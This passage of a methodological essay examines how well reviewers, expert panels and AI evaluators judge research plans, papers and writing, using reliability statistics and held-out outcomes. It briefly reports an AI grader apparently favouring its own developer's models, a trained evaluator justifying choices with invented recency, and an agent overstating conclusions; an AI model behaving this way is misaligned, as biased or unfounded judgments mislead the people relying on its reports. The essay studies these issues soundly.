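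In 2021 the correlation between the committees' scores was 0.575 initially and 0.586 in the final round, so discussion barely brought them closer. With a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.3, a conference would need roughly ten reviewers per paper to reach a reliability of 0.8.

### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

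Srinivasan and Morgenstern think a less interesting explanation, called restriction of range, is likely. The committees accepted papers largely based on their scores, so the accepted papers' scores are all high and differ little. When one quantity hardly varies, it can't correlate strongly with another, even if the two are related across the full set.

We can estimate how much of the drop comes from the narrower spread of scores among accepted papers. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter has about half the spread of the full set. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.29 among all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.051 is lower, but its standard error is 0.049, so the difference could be chance. The estimate assumes that acceptance depended only on the score and that the traced papers were typical of the rejected ones. Even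 so, reviewers may have been about equally accurate across the whole range of papers.

Answers to other questions on the review form predicted citations better than the quality scores did. Reviewers' answers on whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with accepted papers' citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, which may also help it attract citations. If so, citations partly depend on clarity, and their low correlation with quality scores is weaker evidence against the reviewers. Researchers can also test a panel against other outcomes, such as the results of experiments that its members try to predict.

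### Professionals comparing deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert panels to judge AI models on ordinary professional work. Experienced people in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and estate agents, turned work from their own jobs into tasks, each with a finished deliverable. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human deliverable with an AI model's, both unlabelled. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since.

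The graders could sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Patwardhan and colleagues found an average agreement of 70.8% between experts. They scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. If one grader chose a tie and the other a win, that counted as half an agreement, so 70.8% is not the share of comparisons on which experts gave the same verdict.

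The 82% accuracy figure doesn't follow directly from an agreement score calculated this way. If one deliverable is always better and each expert independently declares a tie 20% of the time, an agreement of 70.8% would mean that an expert picks the better deliverable 71% of the time and the worse one 9% of the time. Two experts like this would give the same verdict in only 55% of comparisons.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' deliverables are easier to tell from human ones and less likely to win. Lopsided results also raise agreement even when graders have no skill. If every grader chose the human deliverable 90% of the time, regardless of the task, two graders would agree 82% of the time.

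GDPval also has an automated grader, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only 5 percentage points more often, but the difference in accuracy may be larger. If there were no ties and all errors were independent, the experts would be right 82% of the time and the grader 74%. The grader did worse on output from capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

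### Trained readers and general readers

A panel's verdict can depend on who sits on it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one on the same subject, without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 trained writers, none of whom judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

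When the AI models had only instructions and sample passages, the two groups preferred opposite texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing, though general readers did so by a wider margin.

They report these preferences as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they are. For example, the ratio of 1.87 for trained readers and fine-tuned text corresponds to choosing the AI passage 58% of the time. The table's figures for individual readers are approximate and come from the same conversion. Its panel figures come from *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which counted majority votes.

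| Share choosing the AI passage for writing quality | AI with instructions and samples | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual trained readers | about 27% | 58% |
| Individual general readers | about 57% | 70% |
| Panels of three trained readers | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Panels of five general readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The difference between the panels shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The larger set of individual judgments, which included more general readers, still showed a clear difference after fine-tuning. The two papers appear to share their trained readers and many of their texts, so they aren't independent evidence. The two columns also cover different authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change.

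The general readers hardly agreed with one another. On writing quality, their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. If we treat these figures as single-rater reliabilities, a panel of six trained readers would have a reliability of about 0.8. It would take 46 general readers to match that, and a panel of five would reach only 0.30. A large enough sample can still establish which text the public prefers on average, but this doesn't show that most members of the public share that preference.

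The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence structure, and pointed to particular lines. One general reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. That complaint is fair from someone who wants an easy read, but it is a mistake when judging how well the passage imitates Wallace.

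Trained readers may have had a low opinion of the AI's first attempts because the writing was weak, because they recognised a chatbot's style and marked it down, or both. Passages that a detection program confidently identified as AI-written did worse with them, and part of this effect came from clichés, which are a real weakness. Fine-tuning made the AI's text both less clichéd and harder to identify, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

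### Who counts as an expert

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose trained writers as judges because a good writer is also likely to be a good reader. This is plausible, but studies of route-drawing give some reason for doubt, because people who draw nearly optimal tours are much less successful at picking the shortest of four tours. Patwardhan and colleagues required task writers to have at least four years' experience and to pass an interview and a quiz. These requirements show that someone knows the job, but not that they can tell good work from slightly better work.

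Another option is to ask people who have worked on the same problem to judge the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. An author of the original study then graded each paper.

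Both authors confidently rejected the agent's work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data. In one paper, it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. An author who has spent months on the question is well placed to notice such an unsupported conclusion, which a conference reviewer with a few hours might miss.

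Kirgis and colleagues also object to conference review as a test of AI research because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted ten papers, each with that chance, at least one would be accepted about 80% of the time.

However, the authors who graded the agent's work knew that an AI had written it, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the papers had faults that anyone could check, such as both exceeding the conference's page limit. But because the faults were so obvious, the study didn't test whether the authors could rank two sound papers.

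The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it may have recognised poor work or may just reject everything, and two bad papers aren't enough to tell which. The same doubt applies to the authors, since nobody gave them a strong paper that took a different approach from theirs. A better test would have another human team work on the same question and have the authors grade both papers without knowing who wrote them.

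Even co-authors disagree about the merits of their own work. When they ranked their joint papers in a NeurIPS 2021 survey, described by Beygelzimer and colleagues, they disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time. If a true order exists and their errors are independent, each author is right at most 79% of the time. Few people could know these papers better, so the disagreement probably comes less from ignorance than from different ideas of what makes a paper valuable.

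An organiser should therefore choose experts to suit the purpose of the work and say who they were. Either literary editors or members of the general public can be the right panel for a short story, depending on where it will appear. For GDPval's deliverables, the client who has to use a report might be a better judge than another professional who could have written it.

### Work the panel could not have produced

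People can often recognise work that they couldn't have done themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers preferred fine-tuned AI text to passages by writers from their own circle, and their agreement on writing quality rose to 0.67, so they could still rank the work fairly consistently. But the AI had learned from authors these readers already admired, so the result doesn't show whether they could also recognise writing that was better in an unfamiliar way, which would be a harder test.

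Rating scales can also be too limited to distinguish among the best work. In 2014 the highest score a NeurIPS reviewer could give was 10, for a paper in the top 5% of those accepted, "a seminal paper for the ages". If one paper deserved a 10, a reviewer could not give a far better paper a higher score. Work that gets top marks from every member of a panel may therefore still have a lot of room for improvement.

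Direct comparison avoids this ceiling. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because they can replace the human deliverable with a stronger model's output and continue measuring win rates. But a new baseline doesn't make the graders better. If they can't tell two excellent reports apart, the win rate will stay near 50% even if one is much better.

Agreement between experts could help show when a panel reaches this point. As AI models approach the human standard, experts should agree less, because the deliverables are closer in quality. If models then move well past that standard, agreement should rise again, with most experts preferring the AI's work. If agreement stays low while other evidence shows that the models are still improving, the panel has probably stopped noticing the improvement. High agreement would be harder to interpret, since the experts might all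 be responding to better formatting.

Experts may also change their standards when they learn who did the work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing. Some questioned their criteria, and some came to value the process and intention behind a text more than its effect on the page. Valuing these is reasonable, but a panel that starts doing so has changed its standard, so its earlier and later verdicts aren't comparable.

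The value of a panel's verdict at this level depends on what the work is for. If a story is meant to please certain readers, their preference is close to a direct measure of its quality, however skilled the writer is. A research plan is meant to lead to true and useful results, and whether it does so doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. Approval from a panel that couldn't have devised the plan may therefore show only that it has no obvious errors.

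## Held-out outcomes: experiments, citations and readers

A panel's opinion of a research plan is partly a forecast, which people can check by carrying out the plan. The same test works for any evaluator. The evaluator records its choice between two plans before the results are known, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it chose the plan that did better.

The evaluator must judge the work without knowing the result, and the verdict must not affect the result. If a funder gives more money to the plan the evaluator prefers, that plan may do better because of the money.

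Carrying out an idea shows whether it works, for example whether a new method makes a program more accurate. Citations, downloads and sales show how people respond to the finished work, but a method that works well may attract no attention.

### Scores before and after the work is done

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the team's 2024 study of AI-generated research ideas. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher chose topics they knew and received a random idea from them. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Reviewers in the earlier study had already scored the same ideas as proposals.

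| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas these differences could be chance. The drop in scores from proposal to finished work is a firmer result. It was significantly larger for the AI ideas on every measure, and 1.3 points larger on the overall score. So the reviewers' early preference for the AI ideas did not predict better papers.

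Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the experimental results. They also noticed problems that had not been apparent in the proposals, such as missing comparisons and high computing costs.

The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, but none altered the central method. For six AI ideas, they ran an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human judges, and reviewers could reasonably count this change as a weakness. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

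Within each group, an idea's score as a proposal was in most cases only weakly correlated with its later score. This is less certain than the difference between the groups, because a correlation based on 19 or 24 ideas has a standard error of more than 0.2. The later scores also depend partly on judgment, because reviewers saw experimental results but still had to decide how good the paper was.

### Predicting which method will win

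In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results instead of reviewers' scores. They collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. An AI model described each method without giving its results, and the evaluator predicted which had won on more benchmarks. Student annotators checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. They found that 11% of the labels were wrong in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the fourth.

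The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined it with a program that looks up related papers. This system was right on 77% of the test pairs. For comparison, 25 experts in language processing judged 45 pairs from areas they knew. Five experts judged each pair, and each judgment took about nine minutes.

The experts' majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 27 (60.0%), but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their results on the same pairs. With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the system runs from about 50% to 77%, and its seven-pair lead over the majority could be due to chance.

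The experts also agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, so a majority vote had little shared opinion to reveal. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The pairs may have been hard, since the system also did worse on them than on the full test.

Wen and colleagues report that models without fine-tuning did no better than random guessing, with GPT-4.1 at 51.9%. That comparison is too harsh, because an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right method in both presentation orders. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 80% of pairs, its accuracy on a single reading would be about 62%. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by making the models' answers more consistent.

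Several checks tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method had little effect, and the system did about as well when the older method had won. Another check used an AI model to list 289 features the system might rely on, such as how specialised a method is. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not. It seems to use such features without depending on any one of them.

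Conference papers may also make the task unrepresentative, because researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on unpublished ideas from Si's research programme, which experts had carried out. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result could be due to chance. How good 63.6% is also depends on how often the new ideas won. If they beat their baselines in 21 of the 33 cases, always choosing the new idea would have been equally accurate.

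### Accuracy and the size of the difference

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, sorted pairs of research ideas by the gap between their results, which gives something close to a discrimination curve. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards in language processing and measured each gap in standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to name the winner. An answer again counted as correct only if it was right in both orders of presenting the pair.

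| Gap in results | Trained Qwen3-8B | GPT-5, high reasoning | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 70.9% | 61.9% | 494 |
| About 2 | 85.6% | 61.3% | 284 |
| About 3 | 84.6% | 56.0% | 91 |
| All pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% | 869 |

The trained model's accuracy rises with the gap and then levels off. GPT-5's accuracy does not rise, which suggests GPT-5 was responding to qualities only loosely related to benchmark scores.

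Part of the trained model's advantage on wide gaps may come from recognising the newer method. Mule and colleagues found that all but one of the trained versions they checked had a strong bias towards newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. Newer methods usually beat much older ones on a leaderboard, but that doesn't help someone choose between two ideas proposed this week.

The training carried over only partly to other material. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Nobody had sorted these pairs by the size of the gap, so some may have been close calls. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the same version scored 67.5%, while the larger system trained on pairs of that type scored 77%.

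That version was also supposed to explain its choices, but its explanations became shorter and more superficial during training. It sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea more recent, though neither description gave a date. So an evaluator can predict outcomes fairly well without giving a researcher a useful reason to prefer one idea over another.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

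In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can also predict how much an idea will help. Three AI models each proposed and carried out 96 changes to working programs for eight past Kaggle competitions, and 269 of the 288 changes were usable. Five models then read the original program, its score and the proposed change, including the new code, and predicted the new score.

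Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the actual changes best, with an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.7). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, had 0.13. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it. The proposers succeeded often enough that a forecaster who knew only which of the two each idea was meant to do would have been right about 74% of the time. The forecasting models were not told this, but they may have guessed it from some of the proposals. In ordinary research, every idea is meant to help, so the outcomes vary less and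 are harder to tell apart.

The paper concludes that all five models underestimated the size of the changes. For every standard deviation of actual change, Opus 5.5's predicted change rose by only 0.61. But a sensible forecaster who can't foresee everything should show this pattern. The largest outcomes tend to be those in which unforeseeable effects pushed in the same direction as the foreseeable ones, so the forecasts fall short of them. To find out whether forecasts are too timid, one has to ask what happened, on average, after a forecast of a given size:

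actual change per unit of predicted change = R² / (predicted change per unit of actual change)

For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so when it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The other models' figures were between 0.6 and 0.7, so all five overestimated the effects they predicted.

### Citations as the outcome

Citations exist for millions of papers, so they provide far more data than experiments do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 training pairs from papers published up to 2024. Each pair contained two papers from the same subfield and about the same time, one with clearly more citations than the other. The team trained models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts.

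The best model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, was right in both orders on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. Training had raised its accuracy from 69.7%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without it. Further tests checked whether the model had learned something more general than which older papers were popular:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
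| Papers published after the model's release | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A separate version, trained only on computer science, improved by 3.4 percentage points on mathematics and 6.5 on physics. Tong and colleagues also tested 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer scientist as an author, and 245 pairs matched by topic. The two main models still gained between 8 and 12 points on these pairs. They therefore can't have relied only on recognising famous authors, institutions or broad topics, though the author-matched papers may have had different co-authors or received different publicity.

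The tests leave out close comparisons. In the main test, one paper needed at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more, so a pair with 100 and 60 citations would be excluded. For the review scores, the team used only papers near the top and bottom of each year's ratings. The results therefore cover only easy comparisons and don't show whether the model could rank two good papers.

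The model also judges finished work, because an abstract usually reports the results. Someone deciding which project to start doesn't have results yet. Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a model that proposes new ideas. When asked which of two ideas would get more citations, three other AI models chose the trained model's idea over its untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so that result hasn't been checked against a held-out outcome.

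### Identical songs in parallel markets

If a paper could be published again in the same field in the same month, its citation count might be quite different. Nobody can repeat a paper's publication, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw no information about other people's choices. They divided the rest among eight other groups, where visitors saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group had the same songs and started with no downloads.

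The same songs became hits in some groups and not in others. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the independent group. Both effects grew stronger when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. Appeal still mattered, because the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

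Early downloads attract attention, which leads to more downloads, so a small accidental lead can grow. The experiment shows that we can't tell a good song from a lucky one by looking at a single run, however many people took part. Citations may grow in a similar way when researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, but the experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is in science, where readers have more reason to examine the work.

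### How noise limits a perfect judge

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of a work's quality q and luck e, and luck is unrelated to quality. The reliability of the outcome is the share of its variation that comes from quality:

ρ = Var(q) / Var(Y)

A perfect judge knows q exactly but can't predict luck. The correlation between this judge's scores and the outcome is

corr(q, Y) = Cov(q, q + e) / (SD(q) × SD(Y)) = SD(q) / SD(Y) = √ρ

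When the outcome's reliability (ρ) is 0.5, even a perfect judge's ratings of quality have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the outcome. If quality and luck both follow a bell curve, the perfect judge would choose the winner from a random pair with probability ½ + arcsin(√ρ)/π.

| Reliability of the outcome | Highest correlation for a judge of quality | Highest accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
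| 0.3 | 0.55 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 90% |

An evaluator that picks the work with the better outcome in 70% of random pairs may be mediocre or nearly perfect at judging quality, depending on how reliably the outcome reflects quality. If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to luck in the outcome, its correlation with quality is its correlation with the outcome divided by √ρ, where ρ is the outcome's reliability. For example, a correlation of 0.35 with an outcome of reliability 0.5 implies a correlation of about 0.5 with quality.

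This correction requires an estimate of ρ. The most direct way to get one is to produce the outcome twice, because the correlation between two independent repetitions equals the reliability. The parallel music groups provide such repetitions, as would the results of two teams that separately carried out the same research ideas. If the reliability is 0.5, averaging two repetitions would raise it to 0.67 and raise the highest possible correlation from 0.71 to 0.82.

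Bansal and colleagues measured each idea's effect only once, so they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could have done. In a separate test, they had two AI models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that most of the forecasters' errors were not due to noise. But for 25 ideas the two results were identical, probably because the programs fixed their random choices in advance. Runs with different random choices might have varied more.

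### Popularity and quality

The limit in the table applies to someone who judges only quality. A judge who can also predict the other influences on an outcome may exceed it. Suppose quality explains 30% of the variation in citations, publicity 40% and luck 30%, and the three are unrelated. Scores from a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of 0.55 with citations. Scores from someone who ignored the research and looked only at publicity would have a correlation of 0.63, so that person would appear to be the better judge.

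An evaluator trained on citations is likely to learn features that attract citations without making a paper better. Tong and colleagues found that their model could also predict review scores and online attention, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because fashionable topics and confident abstracts may appeal to reviewers and journalists as well as to researchers choosing what to cite.

Citations also combine the choices of many people with different aims. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare proposals, and some preferred opposite proposals from the same pair. A researcher therefore can't tell from a citation count which project suits their own priorities.

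Experimenters can often judge writing by a measure closer to its purpose than popularity. The clinic choosing a vaccination leaflet, for example, could give each version to a random half of new parents and test which group can explain the risks better. The more effective version might not be the one that parents share most often.

### Skill, delay and leakage

When one team carries out an idea, the result depends on the team's skill as well as the idea. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random so that better researchers wouldn't systematically receive either the human or the AI ideas. Chance could still produce differences between the groups. Researchers given AI ideas knew their topics slightly better but spent 94 hours on the work, compared with 113 for those given human ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. The comparison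 between groups is therefore reasonably fair, but a low score for any single idea may reflect the person who carried it out.

In Bansal and colleagues' smaller experiments, who implemented an idea rarely mattered when the idea specified the exact settings. It mattered more when the idea left choices open, such as which extra data to use. A research plan usually leaves many more choices open than a change to a short program, so the implementer's skill probably matters more for research plans.

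Delay is a bigger problem when work is judged by its reception than when it is judged by a short experiment. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future, but they counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. A paper that becomes influential after ten years could lose such a comparison. Waiting longer would give a better measure, but by then the AI model being tested would be long out of date.

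The longer an outcome has been public, the more likely it is to be in an AI model's training data, so a correct answer might reflect memory rather than judgment. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring at least one method in every test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, and by limiting the model's searches to papers from before that cutoff. Tong and colleagues tested a model on papers published after its release, which also reduces the risk.

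A description can also leak the outcome, even to a model that has never seen the work. Wen and colleagues took their descriptions from papers whose authors already knew which method had won. An author may explain the winner more carefully or present the loser as a simple baseline, and removing the numbers does not remove this difference. The safest approach is to store the original proposals before anyone starts the work and have the evaluator judge those.

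### Ideas that nobody carried out

Rejected ideas usually have no outcome. If a foundation funds the 20 proposals that its panel ranks highest out of 200, it can later check how well the panel ordered those 20, but not whether some of the other 180 would have done better. The same kind of selection complicated the comparison of NeurIPS reviewers' scores with later citations.

The foundation could fund ten of the other 180 by lottery. Each would represent 18 rejected proposals, so the foundation could weight its result by 18 when estimating the panel's accuracy over the whole pool. With only ten projects the estimate would be rough, but without them the panel's rejections would go untested. Si and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they did not choose ideas by their scores. Of the 66 researchers who joined the study, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because the idea was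 too vague to carry out.

Even if someone carried out all 200 proposals, the results would rank those proposals only against each other. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, a program identifies the author of a passage. Adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions reduced the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. The experiment shows how much this idea helped, but a change that nobody proposed might have reduced the score much further.

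## Pairs whose better member is known in advance

Held-out outcomes take time to arrive and depend partly on luck. An experimenter who already knows which of two works is better can test an evaluator immediately. One way to get such a pair is to take two works that a computer has already scored and hide the scores from the evaluator. Other ways are to pair a good piece of work with a deliberately worsened version, or an early draft with a later one.

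### Withholding a computed score

Suppose two programs plan delivery routes, and one produces routes 4% shorter than the other on the same maps. An evaluator who may read the programs but not run them has to judge the two approaches, much as a reviewer judges research plans. The experimenter knows which program is better and by exactly how much. FrontierCS could supply scored programs for such a test, but three tests from 2026 use machine learning instead.

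In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 competition tasks and formed 18,438 pairs from them. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the program with the better test score 61.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Always choosing the more complex program would have been right 50.8% of the time. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so the results rest on far fewer than 18,438 independent cases.

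The models also read a report on each task's data, which might warn that one category was rare. With the code alone, accuracy was 56.7%, and adding an irrelevant report left it at 56.8%, so the relevant report's content mattered. Running both programs on a validation set takes hours and gave the right order 72.2% of the time. Reading the code and the relevant report therefore improved on guessing by about half as much as running the programs did.

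DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have been about as good at ranking five programs at once as at ranking two. It put the best of five first 31.1% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 50% for two programs. The correlation with the true order stayed between 0.22 and 0.25. Zheng and colleagues instead treat the 31.1% as a sign that the model can't handle longer lists.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,000 pairs, excluding near-ties. They also let an AI agent run small pilot experiments before a model chose.

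| Test | Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Code | 56.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Code and a report on the data | 61.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Validation runs | 72.2% |
| Foster and colleagues | Plans, code and scores of earlier programs | 64.7–67.4% |
| Foster and colleagues | The same, plus 5 minutes of pilot experiments | 78.5% |
| Foster and colleagues | The same, plus 4 hours of pilot experiments | 84.0% |

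The right answer in this second test was the program whose later revisions reached the best score. A program that scored 0.70 and led to one scoring 0.85 would count as better than a program that scored 0.75 and led to one scoring 0.80. The agents had spent more revisions on programs that scored well early, so the right answer partly reflects how many revisions each program received. The evaluators also saw the scores of earlier programs for the same task, which a judge of research plans would not usually have.

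These averages combine pairs with large and small differences in score. GPT-5 was right 59.0% of the time on a similar set that included near-ties, compared with 64.7% without them, but other settings may have differed too. Zheng and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could sort the pairs by the difference in score and plot a discrimination curve.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), AI models saw the first 20% of two training runs and predicted which would end with the lower loss, a measure of error. The paper counts only pairs above a minimum gap. When the runs differed in learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the models predicted every pair correctly. Picking whichever run was already ahead did equally well, so the perfect score is not evidence of good judgment. When the runs differed in how the learning rate fell towards the end of training,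 Claude Opus 5 was right on 73–77% of 33 pairs, with an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way.

Some of the programs in these tests also contained faults. All the programs in Zheng and colleagues' collection ran, but some were logically incomplete. In the tests by Foster and colleagues, models were right slightly more often when their explanations discussed whether the code was correct (66.9% against 63.9%). An evaluator who finds a bug can pick the better program without recognising a better approach. To test whether evaluators can recognise a solution that is valid but inferior, an experimenter would have to remove the pairs in which the weaker program has a fault.

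### Weakening a good piece of work

Developers of automatic text metrics have long tested them by damaging a text, for example by shuffling its sentences, and checking that the score falls. *LongEval* (2025) applies the same idea to an AI judge of long documents. The researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of a document's sections with sections from other documents. The score the judge gave for following instructions fell from 88% to 52%, but a document made up mostly of other documents' sections still got more than half marks.

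More recent tests use subtler damage. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes 2,092 pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. The researchers rated how subtle each error was and tried up to three times to improve those that were too obvious. About a fifth (431) were still too obvious, and 254 of these were important omissions. Omissions therefore seem hard to hide, which is a problem for anyone who wants to weaken work by removing a key insight.

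Evaluators can also miss serious faults. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) took a project that had scored well and planted a different fault in each of seven copies. Seven AI models graded each copy, and the score changed substantially only when simulated data replaced the real data. The marking rules gave zero for simulated data, so the graders had an explicit instruction to look for it.

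Evaluators may also respond too little to changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges usually noticed when an edit made a claim broader but mostly missed edits that made it more certain. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes that shouldn't affect a verdict but only 0.319 for responding to changes that should.

To test for valid-but-inferior work, an experimenter has to weaken it without adding an error. Suppose a plan to test a tutoring programme assigns pupils to tutoring at random and compares their exam marks. The strong version also uses last year's marks, which the school already has, to allow for differences between pupils. The weakened version ignores them. Both plans would give the right answer on average, but the strong one is more precise. In a large trial, if the two years' marks have a correlation of ρ,

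variance using last year's marks = (1 − ρ²) × variance without them

With ρ = 0.7, the strong plan has 51% of the weakened plan's variance, so the weakened plan would need almost twice as many pupils to be equally precise. The weakened plan contains no error, and the experimenter knows which plan is better and by how much.

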